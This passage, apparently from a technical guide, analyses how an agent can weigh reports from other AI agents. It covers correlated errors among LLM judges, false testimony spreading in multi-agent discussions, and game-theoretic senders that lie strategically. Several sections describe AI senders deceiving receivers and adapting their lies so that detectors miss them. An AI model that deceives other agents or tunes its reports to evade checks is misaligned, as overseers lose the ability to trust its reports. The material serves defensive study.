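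The receiver has to estimate the costs M, F and H from its own records. For M, the payments agent needs the average loss from a wrongly paid refund after any money is recovered. For F, it needs to know how many genuine customers complain, wait or leave after a rejection. For H, it needs to know how long Alice takes to answer and how often she is wrong.

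## Whether the signals are independent

In the earlier example with two checkers, both alarms together raised the probability that a claim is false from 10% to 90%. Each alarm multiplied the odds by 9, which is correct only if the checkers are conditionally independent. Suppose instead that the second checker tends to follow the first, so that after a first alarm it also flags 95% of the false claims and 60% of the true ones. The second alarm then multiplies the odds by only 0.95 / 0.6, or about 1.6, and the final probability is 61%.

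If each checker still flags 90% of all false claims and 10% of all true ones, testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem. For 1,000 claims, the results are:

| Result of the two checks | False claims | True claims | Probability that the claim is false | The same, if the checkers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two alarms | 85.5 | 54 | 61% | 90% |
| One alarm, one clear | 9 | 72 | 11% | 10% |
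| Two clears | 5.5 | 774 | 0.7% | 0.14% |

This wouldn't change how the payments agent handles refunds, because 61% is still far above its 4% cut-off. It would change how the agent handles the warehouse question, where it should reject an answer only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be false. At 61%, the agent should use the answer, but if it assumed independence it would reject it.

Dependence can also help. If the second checker is especially good at catching what the first one misses, the pair catches more false claims than two independent checkers would.

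Agents' errors can be dependent because the agents learned from similar data, rely on the same evidence, or communicate with each other. Each cause needs a different remedy. For example, using models from different companies does not help if they all read the same false document.

### The jury theorem and the effective number of votes

The usual argument for asking many agents comes from the jury theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to a group that votes between two answers. If each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, approaching 100% accuracy. This is why a majority of eleven agents that were each right 80% of the time was right 98.8% of the time.

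If each member is right less than half the time on a claim, a larger group does worse, and a good average accuracy can hide such claims. Suppose each agent is right 95% of the time on four claims in five, but only 20% of the time on the fifth, perhaps because its wording misleads all of them in the same way. Each agent's average accuracy is still 80%. A majority vote of eleven agents is right on nearly all of the easy claims and about 1% of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is also about 80%, almost no better than one agent's.

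The *effective number of votes* measures this loss. Leslie Kish published the formula in 1965 for surveys, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. If one vote has variance v, the average of k independent votes has variance v / k. If the errors have a mean correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r. The k votes are therefore worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

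independent votes. With no correlation they are worth k votes, and with perfect correlation they are worth one. As k grows, the result approaches 1 / r, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand agents are worth less than two independent ones. The eleven agents above have r = 0.56 and are worth 1.7 votes. The two dependent checkers are worth about 1.3.

A receiver can't put this number directly into Bayes' rule because it is an average over all claims. The receiver needs to know how likely a particular combination of alarms is when the claim is false and when it is true.

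### Nine judges worth two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine language models from seven model families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had answers from 100 people, and the most common answer counted as correct. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes.

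The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. Kohli also simulated judges that made the same kinds of errors at the same rates, at each of three difficulty levels, but voted independently. Their majority was right about 94% of the time. The real panel barely beat its best member, which scored 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong. A receiver that treated unanimity as near proof would therefore be wrong hundreds of times more often than it expected.

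Changing the prompt's wording or the models' temperature (the randomness of their answers) made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation, and the panel was then worth only 1.94 votes.

### Why reweighting recovered so little

Kohli also tried to close the gap between the real panel and the simulated one by giving some judges more weight than others. Weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid–Skene estimates each judge's typical errors from patterns of agreement, without using the correct answers. It lowered the score to 70.7%, since correlated judges can look reliable merely because they agree. On a different dataset it closed 10.5% of the gap, the best result from any stable method. A method based on the correlations between judges closed 20.6% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority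 vote on another.

Weighting the judges could help little on the main dataset because they were so similar. Their accuracies ranged from 64% to 72%, so weights proportional to accuracy were almost equal. In most of the panel's failures, at least one judge was right, but no judge was right consistently enough in those cases for fixed weights to recover the answer. On 51 pairs, all nine judges were wrong, so no weighting could have helped.

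Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting scheme could get around the correlation. Giving all the weight to the best judge is itself a weighting scheme, and on one of the other datasets it would have raised the score from 77.7% to 84.2%, closing nearly half of the gap. To identify the best judge, the receiver would need some correct answers, which it could get from its audits.

The exact figure of 2.18 may not apply to a receiver today, because all nine models date from 2024 or 2025. The task is also ambiguous, and a third of the pairs came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But ambiguity can't fully explain the low figure, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. On a task with fixed correct answers, where the judges chose the better of two responses, it was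 worth 1.99.

### Which models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies did little to avoid this in Kohli's panel. Pairs from the same family had only slightly more correlated errors than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families. One of them was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied many more models. They used answers from two public leaderboards with multiple-choice questions and asked how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer:

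| Source | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the HuggingFace leaderboard, the rate of shared mistakes was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. Accurate models shared more of their mistakes even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors, so a panel of each company's best model may be less independent than it seems. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this result, because accurate models would agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong when the key is incorrect.

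It is also hard to tell a model's origins from its name. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two models.

The same problem can arise between a checker and the sender. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes it would also have made. The effect was larger for models from the same company as the grader. A payments agent should therefore avoid a checker built on the sender's own model.

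Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's preferences among the answer letters. In a small exploratory test on 46 graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 and chose the same wrong answer on ten of those (67%, against an expected 31%). GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong answer on ten of 14 (71%, against an expected 38%). GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on six of 12, which could be chance.

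These percentages don't help with a yes-or-no claim, such as whether Alice approved the refund, because there is only one wrong answer and two agents that are both wrong always agree. The payments agent needs the rate at which both are wrong on the same claim.

### Choosing models that fail differently

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict joint failures from ordinary text. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared the models with a compression program. If two texts share many patterns, the program can compress them together into a file not much larger than one alone. They scrambled the texts to estimate how much of the difference came only from how often each character appeared, and removed that part.

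They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. Their measure of joint failure covers how often two models are wrong together and whether they give the same wrong answer. It also adjusts for how likely other models are to choose each wrong answer. Pairs whose texts shared fewer patterns had fewer joint failures, with a rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after adjustment for accuracy and differences in meaning. The direction was the same on all ten benchmarks. Differences in meaning alone barely predicted joint failures.

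A receiver could use this method before it has any audited claims, but it is a weak guide. On a scale where 0 is chance, joint failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar group of pairs to 0.086 for the most different fifth, so even very different models shared mistakes more often than chance. The result also depends on the correction for character frequency, without which more distant pairs had slightly *more* joint failures. Tieman and Markou studied only pairs and did not test whether a panel of distant models makes better decisions.

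### When agreement is still useful

Correlated errors reduce the value of agreement without removing it. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. When at least one disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity multiplied the odds that the majority was right by about 3.9, almost the same as the factor of 4 from a single report by an agent that is right 80% of the time.

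Agreement between several answers from the *same* model is also weak evidence. Ding analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 answers per question from each of several GPT-4.1 models. Higher agreement correlated with higher accuracy in all twelve comparisons, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. But when at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1 model's answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when it reasoned step by step, the majority answer was wrong 28% of the time.

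Ding found that agreement is better used to decide when to stop asking. A rule that stopped once the answers converged needed 60% fewer answers and had the same error rate. Disagreement can also help the payments agent decide when to hold a request and ask Alice, because it takes little work to detect and errors are more common when answers disagree.

### Several reports from one source

Even agents built on unrelated models will make the same mistake if they all rely on one false statement. However many agents repeat an observation, their reports together can't change the odds more than the observation could. If they are all repeating the sender's claim, their reports add no evidence, because the base rate already includes the sender's report.

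*When Truth Is Distributed* shows how one false report can come to look like several. In each of its 120 stories, someone moves an object several times, and each of five agents sees only some of the moves. Two agents witness the last one. The agents read one another's testimony, discuss it for three rounds and vote on where the object is. When all were honest, the group reached a correct majority in 72.50% of runs. When one of the two witnesses lied, this fell to 14.17%. (Both figures leave out that witness's vote.)

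The other witness always told the truth. Even so, in the last round, 70.7% of the remaining three agents' statements endorsed the false testimony and only 25.4% endorsed the true testimony. A receiver that counted endorsements would have favoured the lie by almost three to one, even though each version had only one first-hand witness.

The false testimony also affected the group after the lying witness had left. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the witness testified and then left before the discussion. The group reached a correct majority in about 31% of runs, compared with 77.5% when the witness left without testifying. Across the 120 runs, 273 honest agents still cited the false testimony in the last round, and 197 of them accepted it.

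Adding observers who read the same testimony made the decision more cautious but no more accurate. Three observers who only read the discussion reached a false majority in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants, and a correct majority in 32 runs, compared with 31. Such observers could stop the payments agent from acting on a false approval, but they couldn't tell it whether Alice had approved.

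A claim is harder to trace to its source when agents publish what they believe. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of agents that exchange messages, keep memories and search a simulated web. Some agents promoted fabricated claims, and any honest agent that accepted one published an article supporting it. Another agent could then find articles by several authors that all went back to one fabrication. Up to 96.0% of honest agents accepted the claims, and this share barely fell after the fabricators stopped.

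Acceptance stayed high even in a version where honest agents published nothing, so republishing can't be the whole explanation. The fabricators' articles and the agents' memories remained in that version. Corrections aimed at the specific claim worked better than general warnings, but some agents still believed the claim. A receiver that catches a false report should therefore also look for everything that other agents derived from it, which is possible only if messages record where each claim came from.

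### One party behind two channels

Records and detectors can also share a source. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a system in which an agent may act on a web page only after separate programs certify the facts that the action depends on. One program reads the page's code, another reads the text in a screenshot, and a third reads the description of the page that browsers provide for screen readers.

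Suppose two programs wrongly certify a fact with probabilities e₁ and e₂, and the system requires both to certify it. If their errors are independent, the probability that both are wrong is

e₁ × e₂

If two programs are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25% of the time. Zhang and colleagues multiply error rates in this way for any number of programs, but assume only that each pair is independent. That is enough for two programs but not for three, since three errors can be independent in pairs and still all occur together more often than the product of their rates.

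The bound also fails if one party controls both channels. Whoever writes a web page controls both its code and its appearance, and can put the same false statement in each. In the worst case, the second program is wrong whenever the first is, so the probability that both are wrong is 5%, or 20 times the bound.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but their tests don't measure it. None of their 300 joint attacks on protected channels succeeded. All 100 joint attacks on two unprotected channels succeeded, but each of those channels also failed every time by itself. Channels that never fail or always fail give the same joint result whether or not they are independent, so a useful test would need channels that each fail some of the time. Using several channels did help in another test. With only one channel, 40% of the attacks that planted a false belief got through, while with all three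 the system blocked all 140 unsafe actions.

The payments agent would make a similar mistake if it counted a log from the sender's company as one signal and a detector that reads the log as another. If the company falsifies the log, both signals support the false report. A record from Alice's email provider would be a better second signal, because the company would have to corrupt the provider too to falsify it.

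### Agents that communicate

Keeping agents apart prevents them from influencing one another, but it can also leave each with too little information. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, more than three-quarters of the votes were "unknown" before the agents read one another's testimony. After they read it, but before any discussion, the lie had already produced about 85% of the final gap between the honest and deceptive runs.

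The receiver can avoid some of this by collecting each agent's observations before the agents hear from one another and combining them itself. It would still receive the false testimony, but only once.

A receiver should not treat agents' reports as independent merely because the agents can't message one another. In the network that Yu and colleagues built, agents with no direct link could still find one another's articles on the simulated web.

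### Measuring errors together

These studies used exam questions, sentence pairs and invented stories, and none measured how often two checkers miss the same false approval. To find out, the payments agent would have to run both checkers on a random sample of its own claims, determine whether each claim is true, and count how often each combination of results occurs, separately for true and false claims.

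With the numbers from the first example, the first checker would flag about 90 false claims and 90 true ones in an audit of 1,000. The 95% interval for the second checker's alarm rate would run from about 88% to 98% on those false claims and from about 50% to 70% on the true ones. A claim flagged by both checkers would then have about a 56% to 66% chance of being false. This estimate is precise enough to rule out the 90% that the payments agent would have calculated by assuming independence.

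The share of false claims among those that both signals clear is harder to estimate, because few of them are false. If six of 780 were false, the 95% interval for that share would run from about 0.4% to 1.7%.

Ten yes-or-no signals have 1,024 possible combinations, and each additional signal doubles that number. A receiver with many signals can measure only the few combinations it acts on, such as "every check was clear" or "at least two raised an alarm", and treat each as a single signal with its own likelihood ratio. It must repeat the audit when it replaces a model, adds a data source or lets the agents communicate, because each change can affect how often the signals fail together.

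## What happens when the sender knows the check

An audit measures how well a check works against the senders present at the time, who may not have known about it. A *strategic sender* knows how the receiver checks reports and chooses what to report accordingly. It can raise the base rate p by lying more often and lower the detection rate d by choosing lies that the check tends to miss.

Either change can make past measurements misleading. If a checker has d = 0.9 and f = 0.1 and 10% of claims are false, a cleared claim has a 1.2% chance of being false, well below the payments agent's 4% cut-off for refunds. If senders start to lie in 30% of cases, that chance rises to 4.5%. If d also falls to 0.5, it rises to 19%. A receiver that still used the old rates would calculate 1.2% in all three cases.

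### Messages that nobody checks

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff and that the receiver can't verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a better-informed sender divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in.

For example, suppose an agent knows what share of a job is unfinished, with every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. It wants the receiver to set aside time for 10 percentage points more than is left. The receiver can't trust an exact figure, because the agent would inflate it. But it can trust the agent to say whether the share is below or above 30%. The receiver would then plan for 15% or 65%, the middle of each range. An agent with exactly 30% left wants the receiver to plan for 40%, which is equally far from both, so agents on either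 side of 30% have no reason to name the wrong range.

If the sender always wants the receiver to be wrong, cheap talk conveys no information, because the sender would reverse its messages as soon as the receiver started to follow them.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a sender who faces a penalty for lying, such as the effort of fabricating data. Most senders still exaggerate, but the size of the penalty limits how much. With no penalty, the result is cheap talk, and with an infinite penalty, the sender can stay silent but can't lie.

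A higher penalty for lying can leave the receiver less informed. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) assume that the literally correct wording is an imperfect description of the facts. A higher penalty for literal falsehood makes the sender exaggerate less but also keep closer to the imperfect wording, so its report is less informative. A penalty for creating a false belief makes the report more informative and more exaggerated, and a receiver that expects the exaggeration can correct for it.

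### Adding a detector

In both cheap talk and Kartik's model, the receiver can't detect a lie. The game that Pawlick and colleagues designed gives it an imperfect detector. Suppose the payments agent is looking for a returned item that is equally likely to be in the north or the south warehouse. A rival company's agent knows where the item is and profits if the payments agent searches the wrong place. The game runs as follows:

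1. Chance decides where the item is, and the sender finds out.
2. The sender names a warehouse.
3. The detector raises an alarm with probability d if the message is false and f if it is true.
4. The receiver sees the message and the detector's output, and chooses a warehouse.

Pawlick and colleagues write β for d and α for f. Their p is the probability of each possible fact before anyone sends a message, such as a 50% chance that the item is in the north. It isn't the base rate of false reports, which the sender chooses in this game.

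Pawlick and colleagues look for equilibria in which the receiver updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. None of these equilibria fully reveals the truth. If every message revealed the truth, the receiver would be certain as soon as it read one and would ignore the detector. The sender could then direct the receiver to the wrong warehouse with a single lie. They state this result without proof because they consider it straightforward. A detector that never makes a mistake would be an exception, since no lie could then succeed.

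The receiver also ignores the detector when it already has a strong reason to expect one answer. Suppose the item is in the north warehouse nine times in ten, and the detector has d = 0.9 and f = 0.3. If the sender always says "north", its message reveals nothing about where the item is. An alarm has a likelihood ratio of only 3 in favour of the message being false, so it lowers the odds of north from 9:1 to 3:1. The receiver searches the north warehouse with or without an alarm. If both mistakes are equally bad, this detector affects the receiver's choice only when the prior probability of "north" is between 25% and 75%.

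### More truth without better decisions

When the two warehouses are equally likely and both mistakes cost the same, the sender mixes true and false messages. Here is how 1,000 messages divide for two different detectors:

| Detector | True messages | False messages | Alarms | Clears | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.9, f = 0.3 | 750 | 250 | 225 true, 225 false | 525 true, 25 false | 750 |
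| d = 0.7, f = 0.1 | 250 | 750 | 25 true, 525 false | 225 true, 225 false | 750 |

With the first detector, the sender tells the truth 75% of the time. The receiver believes every message that raises no alarm and disbelieves five in six of those that do. With the second detector, the sender tells the truth only 25% of the time. The receiver disbelieves every message that raises an alarm and believes five in six of the others.

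The truthful shares come from a formula in the paper's appendix: d / (d + f) when d + f is above 1, and (1 − d) / (2 − d − f) when it is below 1. The sender formulas in the paper's main theorems, which would give 87.5% and 12.5%, don't solve the equations in its proof. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019), a later chapter on the same game, repeats the misprint.

The receiver chooses correctly 75% of the time with either detector, even though one sender is three times as truthful as the other. A message that is false three times in four is as informative as one that is true three times in four, because the receiver can reverse it. In both rows of the table, the receiver is about 95% sure which warehouse is right after 550 of the messages and has even odds of choosing correctly after the other 450.

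Telling the truth 75% of the time serves the sender's own interests because the first detector raises many false alarms, so a true message often leads the receiver to search the wrong warehouse. Pawlick and colleagues call detectors *aggressive* when d + f is above 1 and *conservative* when it is below 1. They prove that, when the stakes are equal and the equilibrium is unique, the sender tells the truth at least half the time against an aggressive detector and at most half the time against a conservative one.

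The paper also proves that no strategy of the sender's can change the receiver's average result, so even an irrational sender can't exploit the receiver. With the first detector, for example, the receiver is right 75% of the time whether the message is true or false. After a true message, it is right if there is no alarm, or if it believes the message despite the alarm (0.7 + 0.3 × 1/6 = 75%). After a false message, it is right if there is an alarm and it disbelieves the message (0.9 × 5/6 = 75%).

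A detector with d = 0.8 and f = 0.2 does better, although the gap between its two rates is the same 0.6. The receiver believes cleared messages, disbelieves the rest, and is right 80% of the time whether the message is true or false. Pawlick and colleagues' numerical experiments suggest that, for a given gap between d and f, the receiver does best when the detector misses lies as often as it raises false alarms. They leave the proof to future work, but the pattern follows from the formulas when the answers are equally likely and the stakes are equal.

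The receiver may therefore choose a different threshold when the sender responds to it. The invented checker from the earlier discussion of false alarms has d = 0.93 and f = 0.07 at a threshold of 70, so its two error rates are both 7%. In the warehouse game, the receiver would be right 93% of the time at that threshold, about 79% at a threshold of 90 and about 80% at 40.

A designer might still prefer an aggressive detector if other agents without their own detectors also read the messages. If those agents believed every message, they would be right 75% of the time with the first detector in the table and 25% with the second.

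### How a better detector can help the sender

In Pawlick and colleagues' main example, the sender is a company defending its network, and the receiver is an attacker deciding whether to attack a system. Some of the systems are *honeypots*, decoys that legitimate users never touch. The company can make a honeypot look busy or a real system look idle, and the attacker may notice the pretence.

When 10% of the systems were honeypots, the company did best against an attacker with the most accurate of three detectors. An attacker with a good detector used it and sometimes withdrew, which spared some real systems, while one with a poor detector ignored it and attacked every system. When 40% of the systems were honeypots, the company did best against an attacker with the least accurate detector.

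These results are numerical. One example is enough to show that a better detector doesn't always hurt the sender, but the result depends on the company's particular losses. An attack on a real system does the company great harm, while an attacker that avoids a honeypot does it little. A dishonest sender might similarly prefer a receiver with a good detector to one that rejects every request.

### A sender that always wants the same answer

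An agent seeking a refund aims to get a payment whether or not Alice approved it, rather than to make the payments agent wrong in general. Min and Ederer (2025) study this kind of sender in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*. The detector catches each lie with probability d and, in the main model, never raises a false alarm. The sender commits in advance to a rate of lying that the receiver knows. An operator comes close to making this commitment when it deploys a fixed model whose behavior is publicly known.

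Suppose Alice approved 9,000 of 10,000 requested refunds, and the payments agent pays as long as the chance of a false claim is no more than 4%. Without a detector, the sender can claim approval for all 9,000 genuine requests and for 375 of the other 1,000. The share of false claims is then exactly 4%, so the payments agent pays them all. As the detector improves, the sender lies more:

| Detection rate (d) | False claims of approval | Caught | Paid by mistake |
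|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 375 | 0 | 375 |
| 0.5 | 750 | 375 | 375 |
| 0.625 | 1,000 | 625 | 375 |

The detector catches hundreds of lies but leaves the payments agent no better off. Its 375 mistakes cost $45,000 at $120 each, as much as turning away all 9,000 genuine requests at $5 each. Counting only the lies caught would make the detector seem to work well.

The detector starts to help once d exceeds 62.5%, because the sender is already lying about every unapproved request. At d = 0.8, about 229 refunds go out by mistake. The sender also begins to deny about half of Alice's real approvals. When the detector identifies such a denial as a lie, the payments agent learns that she did approve.

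Min and Ederer prove these results and show that the main points hold even if the detector raises false alarms. The results depend more on the sender's commitment to its announced strategy. If the commitment binds the sender only part of the time, a weak detector can help the receiver, although in some cases a better detector hurts the receiver. In the refund example, improving the detector slightly from d = 0.5 makes no difference as long as the commitment binds at least a quarter of the time. Earlier work on senders with no commitment found that detection does reduce lying.

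### Shared interests and repeated dealings

Many senders share some of the receiver's interests. A subagent that reports on its work, for example, may exaggerate its success but still want the project to go well. *Lies and consequences* (Balbuzanov, 2019) studies a sender of this kind, which wants the receiver to choose a somewhat higher number than the truth justifies. In that model, a detector that catches fewer than half of all lies can be enough for an equilibrium in which the sender always reveals the truth, because the receiver can respond to a detected lie in a way that the sender dislikes more than the result of honesty. A pure opponent is harder to deter because it prefers anything that makes the receiver wrong.

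Raising the detection rate doesn't always help in this model either. If the sender has to name an exact number, full honesty is possible only at intermediate detection rates or with a perfect detector. If such a sender wants to inflate the answer by more than a quarter of the full scale, no imperfect detector produces full honesty. When the sender can also give a range, full honesty is possible at every detection rate above a certain level.

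The games so far last one round. In longer games the sender can build a reputation, but that may not solve the problem. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (Pei, 2020) studies a patient sender who meets a long series of receivers. Each receiver can see all past claims and what turned out to be true. Only the sender knows how much it minds lying.

Suppose 30% of opportunities are good, and the sender always wants the receiver to say yes. If everyone knows the sender doesn't mind lying, it can get a yes at most about 30% of the time in the long run, which is no more than it would get by being honest. If receivers think lying might take away half of what the sender gains from a yes, it can get a yes up to about 49% of the time by building a reputation for honesty, using it up and rebuilding it. A complete and accurate history therefore doesn't stop a sender from lying, as long as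 receivers remain unsure what kind of sender it is.

### Random checks

Checks can also use a lot of resources, so the receiver has to decide how often to make them. Economists study this choice with *inspection games*, in which an inspector tries to make someone follow a rule. Pawlick and colleagues describe the inspector as choosing how often to inspect and whether to trust the other party after seeing the result.

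In a simple version, a check costs k and always finds the truth. Accepting a false report costs the receiver M. A lie gains the sender g if nobody checks and loses it a stake S if somebody does. If fewer than k/M of reports are false, checking costs more than it saves, so the receiver stops, and lying becomes safe. If more than k/M are false, the receiver checks everything, and lying stops paying. The only equilibrium is between these two situations:

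share of false reports = k / M

share of reports checked = g / (g + S)

If asking Alice costs $1.50 and a wrongly paid refund costs $120, 1.25% of requests are false. If the sender gains $120 from a lie and has a stake of $2,280, the payments agent checks 5% of requests. Doubling the stake reduces checking to about 2.6%, but 1.25% of requests are still false. A heavier penalty doesn't make the sender more honest because the receiver responds by checking less.

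The receiver avoids this if it commits to a checking rate and keeps to it even when it finds nothing wrong. If it checks slightly more than 5% of requests, the sender no longer gains by lying. Checking then costs about 8 cents per request, compared with an average of $1.50 for checks and wrong payments without the commitment. A receiver that checks less often after a year without a false report would lose this benefit as soon as senders noticed.

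*Cheap Talk and Lie Detection* (2022) considers which claims to check when the sender wants to look as good as possible. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, senders with excellent results make precise, true claims, and those with the worst results falsely make the same claims. The receiver checks these claims at random. Senders with middling results make a vague claim, which the receiver never checks. A receiver with a small budget could therefore focus its checks on precise claims of excellent work.

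### When the sender can affect the detector

The results for the warehouse game depend on d and f staying fixed. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* makes this assumption explicit by stating that neither player can control the detector's output. If the sender can control it, the receiver loses its guarantee.

Suppose the receiver still thinks that its detector has d = 0.9 and f = 0.3, but the sender has found lies that trigger an alarm only half the time, so d is really 0.5. If the receiver keeps its old strategy and the sender lies every time, the receiver is right 0.5 × 5/6 = 42% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. If it knew the true rate, it could adjust its strategy and be right 58% of the time.

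A sender can adapt in this way without intending to deceive. Suppose an operator tries two versions of an agent, and 10% of each version's reports are false. A checker wrongly flags 10% of true reports from either version, but it catches 90% of the first version's false reports and only 60% of the second's. It therefore flags 18% of all reports from the first version and 15% from the second. If the operator keeps the version that is flagged less often, it will choose the one whose false reports are harder to detect, even though both versions make false reports equally often.

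The evidence discussed so far shows that detectors for present language models weaken when the reports change. Cooney and colleagues' probes weakened on trained lies, and Advani's detectors weakened on reworded messages.

These tests show that a detector can lose accuracy when reports change in ways unrelated to the check. None of them let a sender respond repeatedly to the detector judging it, so they don't measure how far accuracy would fall if the sender changed its reports in order to pass, or how much of that loss the receiver could recover by retraining the detector.

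### How much each view leaves to the sender

Attested records give the sender the least opportunity to deceive the receiver, because the sender can't write them, however much it knows about the check. But it can still choose which genuine record to cite. In Ghosh's benchmark, if a sender had cited only records of actions that were later undone, the receiver would have accepted every lie unless it checked the current state itself.

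When a receiver combines reports from many agents, the reliability of its conclusion depends on how many of the other agents the sender can influence. The sender can't change what those agents saw, but it can mislead the ones that saw nothing, and its operator may control some of the agents. Knowing the voting rule doesn't help a sender that can't influence any of the other agents.

Detectors give the sender the most opportunity to evade the check, because they read text, logs or activations that the sender's own model produced. That opportunity is greater with a classifier that scores the wording of a report, all of which the sender wrote, than with a program that reruns the tests and relies on the sender only for the submitted files.

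Penalties depend on the check the receiver uses to decide who pays. If the payments agent asks Alice about a random 5% of requests, the sender can't predict which ones or affect her answers. But if a detector decides who loses a deposit, a sender can keep its deposit by telling lies the detector misses, just as it can by being honest.

### Measuring a check before and after adaptation

These comparisons are arguments about who can change what, and an experiment could test them. Researchers would fix the check's false-alarm rate, such as at 1% of true reports, and measure its detection rate on senders that don't know about it. They would then tell the senders how the check works, give them a fixed amount of time and computing power to respond, and measure the detection rate again.

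The false-alarm rate has to be the same both times, because a check could otherwise appear to keep its detection rate by flagging more reports, true and false alike. Honest senders may also alter how they write, so the researchers would need to collect new true reports after the change and use them to reset the threshold. To compare the four views fairly, they would have to use the same claims and give senders the same resources against each check.

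Such a test wouldn't need to be very large to reveal a big change. If a check caught 93 of 100 false reports before the senders adapted and 70 of 100 afterwards, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about 13 to 33 percentage points.

A receiver can still rely on the check if the second detection rate is good enough for its decision, even if it is much lower than the first. Suppose Alice approved 90% of the refunds that senders request, and senders claim her approval every time. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 93%, a cleared claim has about a 0.8% chance of being false. If the detection rate falls to 70%, that chance rises to 3.3%, still below the payments agent's 4% cut-off. The agent could keep paying cleared requests as long as the detection rate after adaptation stayed above about 63%.
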